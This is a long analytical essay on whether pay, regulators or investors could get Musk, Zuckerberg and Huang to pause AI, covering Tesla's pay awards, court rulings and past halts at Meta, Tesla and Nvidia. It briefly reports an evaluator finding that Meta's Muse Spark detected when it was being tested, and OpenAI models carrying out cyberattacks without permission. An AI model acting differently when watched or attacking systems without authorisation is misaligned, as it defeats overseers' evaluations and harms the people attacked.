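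So investors and a falling share price could get Zuckerberg to cut Meta's staff, but they could not make him abandon a project he believed in. He has since described AI in similar terms, saying in a September 2025 podcast interview that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little and missing superintelligence was the greater risk.

Zuckerberg does not need pay to pursue his mission in the way Musk might, because Meta already funds his AI project and he could not use money from a pause to build superintelligence. Pay could matter a little more to his other mission, philanthropy. If he keeps his pledge, a $19 billion loss on his Meta shares would cost his family only about $190 million, and the rest would come out of future gifts to causes such as medical research. A board could offer to replace those gifts directly. But his fortune could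 already fund science at his past rate of giving for about 400 years, so he probably would not give up the AI race to fund more.

### Huang's fear of failure

Huang talks more about Nvidia's survival than about changing the world. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025 that the fear of failing drives him more than the wish to succeed, and that for 33 years he has felt the company was 30 days from going out of business. The fear has some basis, since Nvidia nearly ran out of money in 1996 and laid off more than half its staff.

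Huang's decisions fit his account fairly well. In 2013, Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, asked him to become its chief executive. TSMC was then worth about ten times as much as Nvidia and more important to the industry. According to Chang's memoirs, Huang replied, "I already have a job." Someone who mainly wanted status would have had good reason to accept. But Huang owned about 4% of Nvidia and would have owned almost none of TSMC, so money and control may also have contributed to his refusal.

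From 2006, Jensen Huang built support for CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on graphics chips, into all its gaming chips, although most gamers had no use for it. Profit margins suffered for years before AI researchers made CUDA extremely valuable. Huang was willing to disappoint shareholders for a long time, but he did it to secure Nvidia's future, so the case does not show whether mission or the hope of profit motivated him.

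A pay award would do little for someone with this motive, because personal money doesn't protect Nvidia from failure. A halt in sales of its most advanced chips is close to what he says he has feared for three decades. Nvidia made $137 billion in operating profit in fiscal 2026 and could survive a long halt, but its profits do not seem to have reassured him. Guaranteed income for the company during a pause might be worth more to him than any bonus.

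### Which way each motive points in a pause

Fame has so far gone mainly to the people building AI. Time magazine named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025, with Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang among those on the cover. A founder who stopped alone would give up his place in that group, and if his pause prevented a disaster, nobody would see what he had prevented.

Even so, public praise can reward restraint. *Chasing – Or Escaping – The Limelight of Sustainability Media Attention?* combines data on S&P 1500 companies with an experiment on business leaders. It reports that when the media praise companies for sustainability, more narcissistic male chief executives tend to improve their companies' environmental performance, while more narcissistic women may do the reverse. But cutting pollution rarely means giving up a company's main product, so pausing AI would require much more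 of chief executives.

Criticism may be less reliable. HEC Paris, a business school, describes a study of about 12,000 annual observations of American chief executives. Media attacks on their pay were followed by pay about 4.8% lower relative to peers, but only among those for whom being a parent was an important part of their identity.

The biochemist Paul Berg is an encouraging example of someone who stopped and kept his standing. In 1974, he led a group of scientists who asked laboratories everywhere to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Most complied until a conference at Asilomar in California recommended safety rules in February 1975. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, though for his research on DNA, not for the pause. His rivals stopped when he did, so he lost no ground to them. A founder who cares about rank would likewise find it much easier to join a pause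 that covers his competitors than to stop alone.

A safety mission can also lead a founder either to pause AI or to build it. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month and launched it publicly in July, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build a good version himself. This argument is convenient for someone who wants to join the race, but it isn't absurd. A founder who cares only about safety should stop alone if his work adds more danger than his absence would, and he might reasonably think that a more reckless rival would take his place.

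Zuckerberg's letter also supports continuing, but for a different reason. If the alternative to Meta is a few companies directing superintelligence centrally, a pause at Meta would help those companies. Huang argued in early 2026 that frightening talk about AI discourages the investment that would make it safer, so for him too, safety is a reason to continue.

The arguments from Musk and Zuckerberg depend on rivals continuing to develop AI, so a rule that stopped everyone would weaken those arguments considerably. Musk has shown some willingness to accept rules that also apply to his competitors. In August 2024, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it the next month. The bill would have limited Musk's own company, xAI, but it would not have made xAI fall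 behind its competitors, since they would have faced the same requirements.

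## Checking whether past awards changed what Musk did

Tesla has paid Musk through large awards since 2009, and the lawsuit over one of them made public his emails, his negotiations and some of his working hours. That makes him the best available test of whether pay changes what a very rich founder does. But Tesla's history happened only once, so anyone looking for an effect has to estimate what he would have done without the awards.

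### The three awards that paid out

Each award gave Musk options on Tesla shares.

| Award | Size | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Options on 8% of the company, in two halves | First half: stay for three years. Second half: complete four steps in developing the Model S, up to the 10,000th car, within four years | All earned by the end of 2013 |
| August 2012 | Options on 5%, in ten tranches | Per tranche: another $4 billion of market value and one operational target, such as launching the Model X, within ten years | Nine tranches earned |
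| January 2018 | Options on 12%, in 12 tranches | Per tranche: another $50 billion of market value and one revenue or profit target, within ten years | All earned by January 2023 |

The 2012 targets looked steep when the board set them, because Tesla was worth about $3.2 billion and each target required another $4 billion in market value. Five years later Tesla was worth $53 billion, and Musk's holdings had grown from about $981 million to $13 billion.

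The first tranche of the 2018 award required a market value of $100 billion, and the last required $650 billion. Musk could choose from 16 operational targets, eight for revenue and eight for profit, so he could earn up to eight tranches without Tesla meeting any profit target. After exercising the options, he had to hold the shares for five years. He received nothing until the first tranche vested in May 2020, but by April 2022 he had earned 11 of the 12.

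### The "6% for $600 billion" defence

When a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued to cancel the 2018 award, the directors defended it as a bargain, "6% for $600 billion of growth in stockholder value". Musk's share of Tesla could rise from 21.9% to 28.3% at most, and only if the company's value grew by about $600 billion. The award equaled 12% of Tesla's existing shares, but his stake would rise by only about 6 percentage points, mainly because the award's own shares would enlarge Tesla's total. That alone would have limited his stake to about 30%, and Tesla's illustration assumed some further dilution.

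The *Director Defendants' Pretrial Brief* (2022) also said that at least 90% of the value created would go to Tesla's shareholders, but Musk was the largest of them. On $600 billion of growth, the award could pay him $55.8 billion, and his existing stake would gain about $119 billion of the rest. He would receive about 29% of the growth and everyone else 71%, before counting any new shares.

Whether the other shareholders got a good deal depends on how much of the growth the award caused:

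> What the award bought = growth with the award − growth without it

McCormick thought the directors had never tried to estimate what Musk would have done without the award. His existing shares already stood to gain more than $10 billion from each $50 billion rise in Tesla's market value, and he had said he would stay. The directors argued that Tesla thrived because of the award, which she dismissed as "empty rhetoric". They had not proved that Musk's part-time work caused the growth, or that the award caused him to do that work.

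She also found no evidence that any director had discussed whether Musk needed more pay, given what he owned, although a consultant's slides for an August 2017 meeting included the question. The agenda for a call with him that September included a possible commitment to Tesla, but nobody raised it. Musk testified that requiring a minimum amount of time would have been "silly", and Tesla's general counsel thought that asking for one would have been like saying goodbye to him.

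Still, the award cost at most $55.8 billion, so the other shareholders came out ahead if it caused even a tenth of the $600 billion. The directors could justify it on the chance that Musk would otherwise have worked somewhat less or hired someone else to run Tesla, even if they didn't expect him to stop working.

The directors' best argument was about what else Musk could have done. Deepak Ahuja, Tesla's former finance chief, testified that Musk could have appointed another chief executive, accepted growth of 10% or 20%, and gone off to create something that excited him more. The *Individual Director-Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2025) adds that Musk owned about half of SpaceX in 2018, so a dollar of growth there was worth more than twice as much to him as one at Tesla.

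All 12 tranches of the award together would have raised Musk's incentive strength at Tesla from about $22 to $29, compared with $50 at SpaceX. If he had worked wherever growth paid him most, the award would not have kept him at Tesla. It could have made the difference only if he thought Tesla had much more room to grow than SpaceX, or if he cared about the targets themselves.

The two sides also disagreed about how hard the targets were. Paul Gompers, a finance professor who testified for the directors, calculated that Tesla would have to grow like the most successful technology companies in history to meet the revenue targets, and that growing like a successful carmaker would meet few or none of them. McCormick was not persuaded, partly because soon after the grant Tesla had rated three of the operational targets more than 70% likely to be met.

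Later results support Gompers's view. In March 2018, Tesla forecast revenue of $68.1 billion for 2020, but actual revenue was $31.5 billion, so its forecasts had made the targets look easier than they were. But Musk could have met very hard targets for reasons unrelated to the award, so their difficulty does not settle whether the award caused the growth.

### What the Delaware Supreme Court decided

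On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award without deciding whether it was fair. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). They disagreed on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties to shareholders, but agreed that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy.

A court can cancel a contract only if it can put both sides back where they started. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, by Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, explains the court's reasoning that Musk could not take back six years of work and shareholders could not return what they had gained from it. The shares he owned could not count as his payment either, because he had received them before he did the work. Tornetta had not established a right to any other remedy, so the court awarded him $1.

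Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the justices also left open whether a second shareholder vote in June 2024, which again approved the award, had fixed the faults in the first. They therefore neither upheld nor overturned McCormick's finding that the award was unfair.

Neither ruling settles whether the award changed what Musk did. McCormick found only that the directors, who had the burden of proof, failed to show an effect.

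### Musk's work at Tesla before and after each grant

One test is whether Musk gave Tesla more of his time after each grant than before it. He made one of his largest commitments to the company a year before his first award. He became chief executive in October 2008, when Tesla was close to bankruptcy, and that December he put much of his remaining cash into a rescue financing.

The record is most detailed for the 2018 award. In 2017, according to McCormick, Musk typically spent Mondays and Thursdays at SpaceX and much of the rest of the working week at Tesla. By the end of that year he was spending more time at Tesla, which was struggling to mass-produce the Model 3. The board approved the new award after this shift, on 21 January 2018.

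Musk could have been working harder because he expected the award, since he had proposed its main terms in April 2017. But on 30 July, the day after Tesla delivered the first Model 3 cars, he asked to pause the pay talks for a few weeks. They barely moved during the worst months of the crisis, and he restarted them on 9 November, when production was improving.

When Tesla's lawyers then told Musk that his latest proposal came to about 29 million options, he replied that this was more than he had intended and cut it to about 21 million. The difference would have been worth roughly $20 billion at the top targets. He may have been trying to avoid a shareholder revolt, but few people working mainly for the award would have given up so much of it without being asked.

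In 2017, Musk still had three operational targets to meet under the 2012 award. The tranche tied to each was worth less than $300 million, while his existing stake was worth about $11.6 billion and might have become worthless if the Model 3 had failed. The stake explains his long hours better than either award does.

In the pretrial brief, the directors' lawyers described Musk sleeping at the factory in 2018 as a sign of how much the new award motivated him. They also described him sleeping there and moving his desk to the production line under the 2012 award, when Tesla was having trouble with the Model X. The 2018 award was worth 33 times as much as the 2012 one, by accounting estimates at the time of each grant, but Musk seems to have responded to a crisis in about the same way under both.

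In August 2018, five months after shareholders approved the award, Musk announced that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share. That price valued the company at about $72 billion, well below the award's first target of $100 billion. A private Tesla would also have had no daily share price for measuring the award's other market-value targets. The board could have rewritten the award to use private valuations, and Musk dropped the idea within weeks. Still, he wanted freedom from short sellers and quarterly results enough to put the whole award in doubt.

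### What he took on outside Tesla

New commitments elsewhere are easier to date than working hours, and they compete directly for his time.

| Period | Tesla targets still open | New commitments outside Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to 2017 | 2012 award | OpenAI, Neuralink, the Boring Company |
| 2018 to 2021 | 2018 award | No large new company |
| 2022 | The last of the 2018 award | Twitter |
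| January 2023 to July 2025 | None | xAI, the 2024 election, a government post |
| Since August 2025 | 2025 award, from November | Taking SpaceX public after it bought xAI |

The four years from 2018 are the best evidence that an award can keep Musk focused on Tesla. He had the most left to earn then, started no large new company, and left OpenAI's board in February 2018. But Tesla was in crisis for much of that time and SpaceX was expanding quickly, so he may just have been too busy to start another company. He had also helped found three organisations in three years while the 2012 award was in effect.

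Musk's purchase of Twitter is a more informative case. When he agreed to buy it on 25 April 2022, he had earned 11 of the 12 tranches and needed only revenue that Tesla already expected to earn the last. That November he was spending what McCormick called the "lion's share" of his time at Twitter. He had also asked about 50 Tesla engineers to volunteer to help him assess Twitter's engineering team, and no director called him to object.

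If money alone determined where Musk worked, he should have been more attached to Tesla than ever in April 2022. The company was worth about $900 billion, and counting the options he had earned, a 1% change in its value was worth more than $2 billion to him, up from a little over $100 million in early 2018. But he had almost no targets left. This fits the claim by Antonio Gracias, the former Tesla director, that the targets themselves motivated Musk. It also fits a simpler explanation, that he wanted Twitter and no award would have stopped him.

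### Two and a half years without an award

From January 2023, when Musk met the last of the 2018 conditions, until August 2025, Tesla had no award in place that could pay him for future work. The first year of this period is the clearest test because McCormick had not yet cancelled the 2018 award. Musk therefore had no unpaid claim to bargain over, and only his existing holdings gave him a financial reason to help Tesla grow.

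Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and continued to oversee Twitter, but Tesla delivered about 1.8 million cars that year, 38% more than in 2022, and began selling the Cybertruck. No longer having pay targets did not visibly harm Tesla within a year.

After that, the evidence is harder to interpret. In January 2024 he demanded 25% of the votes, and two weeks later McCormick cancelled the award. Any neglect of Tesla from then on could have been a way to put pressure on the board. In June 2024, CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla to X (formerly Twitter) and xAI first. He replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. That may be true, but xAI had become a serious rival to Tesla for his AI work.

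Musk then spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, and from January 2025 he led a government cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. In the first quarter of 2025, Tesla's deliveries fell 13% from a year earlier and its profit fell 71%. Many customers were angry about his politics, though Tesla also stopped production lines during this period to update its best-selling car.

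On 22 April 2025, Musk told investors that he would cut his government work to a day or two a week from May and give Tesla far more of his time. He said this more than three months before the board gave him a new award, although he had reason to expect one. A legal limit of 130 days a year on his kind of government post explains part of the change. His existing stake probably explains part of it too, because Tesla's shares had lost about half their value since December.

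### Since the awards of August and November 2025

The interim award of August 2025 had no performance targets. Musk only had to stay in a senior role for two years to keep the 96 million shares, then worth about $29 billion before subtracting a small purchase price. An award like that can show whether he stays but not whether he works differently, and he forfeited it before the two years were up.

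Musk's political activity is the best evidence that the pay negotiations affected his conduct. In July 2025 he announced that he was forming a new political party. Tesla's directors wrote in September that they had received assurances during the pay talks that his involvement in politics would wind down. He did not go ahead with the party, but he had made little progress on it by then, and within months he was again giving millions of dollars to Republican campaigns.

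In September 2025, a week after the board proposed the larger award, Musk bought about $1 billion of Tesla shares on the open market, his first such purchase in more than five years. Because he was risking his own money, the purchase is better evidence of commitment than a speech. But shareholders were due to vote on the award in November, and the purchase helped persuade them.

Musk has hardly narrowed his interests since that vote. SpaceX gave him two awards of its own in early 2026, bought xAI, and sold shares to the public in June. Tesla's award again doesn't require him to spend a minimum amount of time there. Tesla has moved further towards robots, and in January 2026 Musk announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X and use the space to build Optimus.

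That decision brings him closer to the target of a million robots, but he announced Optimus in 2021, four years before the target existed. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by 2020, and a million robotaxis became another of the 2025 targets. The 2018 award was similar. The directors' lawyers wrote that Tesla had only one plan and that the award's goals were the company's own.

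Because Musk would be working towards the same targets with or without the awards, it is very hard to see whether they had any effect. They also provide limited evidence about whether pay could make him pause AI, since Tesla always paid him to do more of what he already wanted to do and never to stop.

By November 2026, Musk had met none of the targets in the 2025 award. Tesla's market value was $400 billion below the first market-value target. Its 2025 profit, on the measure the award uses, was about $15 billion, and the first profit target is $50 billion. This is weak evidence that the award has failed, since he has until 2035 to meet the targets and waited more than two years for the first tranche of the 2018 award.

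### Why rising share prices prove little

Tesla's share price did not closely track the incentives in Musk's 2018 award, although people who defend the award usually start by pointing out that Tesla's value grew more than tenfold after it. By June 2019, more than a year after the grant, the shares had fallen by almost half. They more than tripled during 2023 and 2024, when Musk had no targets left to meet.

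Shares in other electric-car companies soared too. In 2020, the year Musk earned his first four tranches, Tesla's shares rose about eightfold, while those of NIO, a Chinese carmaker, rose about twelvefold. By October 2022, Tesla's market value had risen thirteenfold since the grant and its annual revenue nearly fivefold, so investors were paying almost three times as much for each dollar of revenue. Musk may have helped create investors' enthusiasm for Tesla, but low interest rates and excitement about electric cars also contributed.

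Musk kept every tranche he had earned even when Tesla's share price fell. After the November 2022 trial, the company's market value dropped to about $380 billion, little more than half the final target.

Luck could also explain some of the targets Tesla reached. When Tesla granted the award, its accounting adviser estimated the award's value by running thousands of random simulations of the share price. Tesla reached the first market value target in about 46% of them and the sixth in fewer than 10%. So even if an award had no effect, about half of companies like Tesla would pass the first target within ten years, and a few would pass many more. Chance alone is a poor explanation for reaching all 12, but people study Musk's award because it paid out so much, and they hear much less about similar awards that paid nothing.

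### What happened after other moonshot awards

Consultants call awards like these "moonshots", very large grants that pay only if the company grows enormously. Several boards copied Tesla's 2018 design, with mixed results.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its founder, Rick Smith, a 12-tranche award in 2018 that required the company's value to rise in steps from $2.5 billion to $13.5 billion. He earned all of it within about five years. Smith owned a far smaller share of his company than Musk did, so the award added much more to his incentives than Musk's did. Axon therefore supports the case for moonshot awards better than Tesla does.

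The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, gave its founder, Jeff Green, options in 2021 that would vest in steps as the share price rose from $90 to $340. The shares passed the first targets in 2024, then lost about two-thirds of their value in 2025. In 2021 Rivian, an electric truck maker, gave its founder, RJ Scaringe, an award with share price targets between $110 and $295. By November 2025 the shares traded at about $15, and the board cancelled the award and gave him a new one with targets between $40 and $140.

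These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample. Broader studies cover large awards, mostly to hired managers. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Raghavendra Rau compared the incentive pay of American chief executives with that of peers at companies of similar size in the same industry. Companies in the top tenth for excess pay earned shareholders about 8% less over the next three years than comparable companies did. The most generous boards may also be the weakest, so the pay may not have caused the poor results. The study still makes it hard to argue that very large awards normally bring better performance.

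There is better evidence that executives adjust their decisions to get paid, at least when the adjustment is small and the goal is near. Benjamin Bennett, Carr Bettis, Radhakrishnan Gopalan and Todd Milbourn studied the performance goals in executive pay at nearly 1,000 American companies from 1998 to 2012. Far more companies narrowly beat their goals than narrowly missed them, which would not happen by chance. Those that just beat a profit goal also tended to spend less on research.

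The closest comparison to Musk is Larry Ellison of Oracle, a founder who already owned more than a quarter of his company. In 2017, Oracle gave him and its two chief executives options tied to its share price, its market value and the growth of its cloud business over five years. By 2021 they had met few of the targets, and the board gave them three more years. A founder who expects an extension like that has less to fear from missing a target, even if he misses it because he paused AI work.

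## Finding what has actually halted AI work at Meta, Tesla and Nvidia

Meta, Tesla and Nvidia have never paid their founders to stop anything, but all three have halted AI work, sometimes for a weekend and sometimes for good. Their reasons are the most direct evidence of what can stop them. In September 2026, the three founders also had to say in public whether they would slow down.

### The founders' answers in September 2026

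On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must improve its models more slowly. He feared that AI able to improve itself would advance faster than companies' ability to control it, and he cited cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had recently carried out without permission. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman, of OpenAI, backed him at once.

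Musk gave up nothing by offering his support. Three days later, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. Expanding isn't hypocritical if he expects his rivals to refuse, but his endorsement is no evidence that he would stop first.

Zuckerberg declined to join calls for a coordinated approach. He wrote on 15 September that every lab already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" for harm, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As proof, he cited Muse, Meta's new AI agent, which he said Meta had held back for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added. Later that month, he still held that a company could pause over safety concerns but that the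 industry should not slow down together, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

Zuckerberg accepts only a pause he decides on himself. That is a strange preference for someone in a race, because Meta would lose less ground if every lab paused than if it paused alone. He may think a coordinated slowdown would protect the labs ahead of Meta, or that governments would end up setting the pace. Either worry fits the value he has always put on control.

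Huang's emphasis changed within weeks. In August he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). On 15 September he told a conference that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Three days later, he said in an interview that he wanted development to go "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He also put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

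These remarks don't quite contradict each other, since a company can work quickly and still hold back a faulty product. But Huang's condition for pausing applies to companies that build models. Nvidia mostly sells chips, and he has not described any circumstances in which it should stop selling them.

### Meta's promises and its record

Zuckerberg controls enough votes that nobody else at Meta can order a halt or overrule one. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other AI companies promised in writing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

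In its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, unless the company could reduce the risk. If a model would give attackers significant help but not enough to succeed, Meta would keep working on it without releasing it. In April 2026 Meta published a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds the risk of losing control of a model.

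Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's promise to stop doesn't apply if a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same ability. The commitment therefore gets weaker as competitors get less careful. Meta's own staff also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, or about three minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue.

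Muse Spark, the model Meta released alongside the new framework, was an early case under it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed signs of detecting that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Such a model may behave better in tests than in real use, which makes the test results less reliable. Meta investigated and decided that the finding was no reason to delay the release.

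Regulators have caused the clearest halts to Meta's AI work. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts, and the European launch of its assistant, because Ireland's data regulator asked it to wait. It began the training 11 months later, days after a German court refused to block it. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator barred Meta from training on Brazilians' posts. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in the country in response, and the regulator lifted the ban at the end of August. Both disputes were about privacy, and Meta resumed as soon as it could.

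Lawsuits have also had an effect. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and deleted the facial data of more than a billion people, months after a judge approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois lawsuit. In January 2026, shortly before it was due to face a child safety trial in New Mexico, Meta announced that it would cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until it had built a version with parental controls. Reuters had revealed the previous August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

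Other projects stopped because they didn't work well. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing nonsense. In 2025 Meta delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, then its largest model, reportedly because engineers could not improve it enough. Meta had still not released Behemoth when it moved on to the Muse models.

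That leaves two cases in which Meta gave safety as its main reason. In June 2023 it published its research on Voicebox, a program that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model because people might misuse it. In the other case, the Muse agent, Zuckerberg may well be right that safety caused the delay, but new software is often late for ordinary reasons, and he was using the delay to argue against a slowdown. Meta gave up little either time, since Voicebox had no customers and Muse still came out within months.

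### What the 2022 share price collapse did not stop

The best test of whether losing money can make Zuckerberg stop a project he cares about came in 2022, when Meta's shares fell 64%. On 26 October, Meta warned investors that losses at Reality Labs, the division building his "metaverse" of virtual worlds, would grow significantly in 2023. The shares fell 25% the next day, cutting his wealth by about $11 billion.

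That week Altimeter had asked Meta to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion, reduce staff costs by at least 20% and cut capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. By the end of 2023 Zuckerberg had cut the workforce by 23% and annual capital spending by about $4 billion. Reality Labs' annual loss rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion.

Investors rewarded the cuts Zuckerberg did make. When he announced a "year of efficiency" in February 2023, Meta's shares rose 23% in a day, and he gained more than he had lost in the October fall.

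They were in effect also offering to pay him to give up most of the metaverse. Keeping to Altimeter's limit would have saved about $11 billion in 2023. If investors had valued that saving at ten times its annual size, Zuckerberg's 13% stake would have gained about $14 billion, when his whole fortune was about $38 billion. The multiple of ten is a guess, but even a multiple of five would have made him almost a fifth richer.

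Zuckerberg may have refused to cut metaverse spending because he expected the project to earn far more than it cost. If so, his refusal doesn't show how attached he was to it. It is still discouraging for anyone who wants to pay him to pause AI, since he seems to expect even more from AI and has said he would rather overspend on it than be late. Persuading him to pause would also be harder than persuading him to shrink the metaverse budget, because investors wanted those cuts in 2022 but would probably punish him for pausing AI now.

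Meta eventually shrank its metaverse work. In January 2026 it cut about a tenth of Reality Labs' jobs, closed several virtual reality studios and moved money towards AI glasses. By then Zuckerberg had found something he wanted to build more, and Meta's shares were not in trouble.

### Tesla's recalls, cancellations and delays

At Tesla, Musk decides what to release, though the directors could in principle overrule him. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can force a recall, and some states can refuse permits for driverless cars. Tesla did not sign the Seoul commitments, although xAI did.

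Musk's calls for caution about AI don't extend to self-driving cars. In 2016 he said that journalists whose negative articles put people off autonomous vehicles were "killing people". He expects the software to prevent many more deaths than it causes, so at Tesla his concern for safety is a reason to develop it faster.

Tesla has halted its driving software on its own initiative at least once. In October 2021 it withdrew a new version within about a day because some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. It sent out a corrected version almost immediately. Musk still had tranches of his 2018 pay award to earn, but the halt was too short to put any of them at risk. The next day, news of a large order from the car rental company Hertz pushed Tesla's value past $1 trillion.

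The other halts to the software involved NHTSA. In early 2022 Tesla removed a feature that let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 vehicles because the software could behave dangerously at junctions. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but complied, and it stopped giving the software to new users until it had a fix. That December it recalled two million vehicles because Autopilot, its simpler driver assistance system, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention.

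Tesla carried out these recalls by sending software updates to the cars, and owners could keep driving, so the word "recall" overstates what happened. NHTSA made Tesla correct specific faults while development of the next version continued. Only the February 2023 recall included anything like a pause, and it applied to people who did not have the software yet.

Tesla ended Dojo, the supercomputer it was building with its own chips to train its driving software, because of cost and competing priorities. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Musk had disbanded the team. He said it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two chip designs. The interim pay award he had received days earlier gave him no incentive to close the project. In January 2026 he said Tesla would restart Dojo because work on its other chip was going well.

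Tesla's robots and robotaxis have been late mainly because they are hard to build. Musk aimed to make about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but Tesla fell far short and reportedly had trouble with the hands and forearms. In January 2026 he acknowledged that the robots were not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. The next month Musk predicted that it could reach half the US population by the end of the year, subject to regulators' approval. At the end of the year it covered Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still sat at the wheel. Musk attributed the slow expansion to caution about safety. That is plausible, because one bad crash could have set back the whole business, so caution would have served his financial interest as well as public safety.

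Musk's halts at xAI, where he faces less opposition, have also been brief. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The company suspended Grok's text replies and released a more capable model, Grok 4, the following day. In January 2026 users were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations.

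### The 2023 pause letter and xAI

Musk is the only one of the three founders who has signed an open letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the letter on 22 March 2023. It proposed a six-month halt that covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs would not agree, but no major lab stopped.

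Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada 13 days before the letter came out. By April he had reportedly bought about 10,000 specialised chips for training AI. xAI introduced Grok in November. In the company's own tests, the model did better than the free version of ChatGPT but worse than GPT-4.

Musk technically kept to the letter's terms, since xAI was not training anything more powerful than GPT-4 and the six months would have ended in September. But signing was in his commercial interest, because a pause would have held OpenAI back while he caught up. It was also consistent with a fear of AI that he had expressed for almost a decade. The pause would have required no sacrifice from him, so his signature is little evidence of whether he would give anything up for one. He would lose a great deal from the same pause today, now that xAI trains frontier models.

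### Nvidia and the export rules

The US government has repeatedly halted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. In August 2022 officials told Nvidia to stop selling its two best AI chips there without a licence. Within about three months, Nvidia was offering a slower chip that complied with the limits. When the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20.

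In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. It estimated that it also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and about $8 billion the next, together roughly 5% of the year's revenue, which still grew by 65%. Nvidia's pay plan automatically lowered the executives' bonus goals to allow for the halt. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, so few sales followed.

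This was the most expensive halt at any of the three companies. Huang fought it, publicly calling the export controls a failure and lobbying the White House to lift them. The government wanted to decide who could buy the chips, not to pause AI for safety, and it did nothing to stop American labs from using more of them.

Nvidia's safety commitments don't cover its chip sales. It joined the Seoul commitments after the summit and has published a risk assessment process, but that process covers the models Nvidia builds, not what customers do with its chips. In August 2025 Nvidia also rejected proposals to build remote off switches into its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. So even if Nvidia stopped selling chips, its customers could keep training on the ones they already had.

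The government is still adding restrictions. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced rules against the routes Chinese companies use to get around the controls (Wright, 2026, *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?*). The Justice Department is investigating alleged export violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Jensen Huang says he’s willing to return to Nvidia*.

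### Eleven days without Huang

Huang's resignation in November was an accidental test of how much depends on the founder. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and told investors that "our ambition will not change". Nvidia kept selling chips. Eleven days is too short to reveal a change of strategy, but nobody at the company suggested one. Replacing a founder who refuses to pause would achieve little unless the board chose a successor to carry out a pause.

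The episode is also the best evidence on whether Nvidia's directors could impose a halt themselves. Formally, they are well placed to do so, because Huang is the only director who isn't independent and Nvidia lets shareholders call special meetings. The directors accepted his resignation even though his departure cut the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. On 17 November the new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

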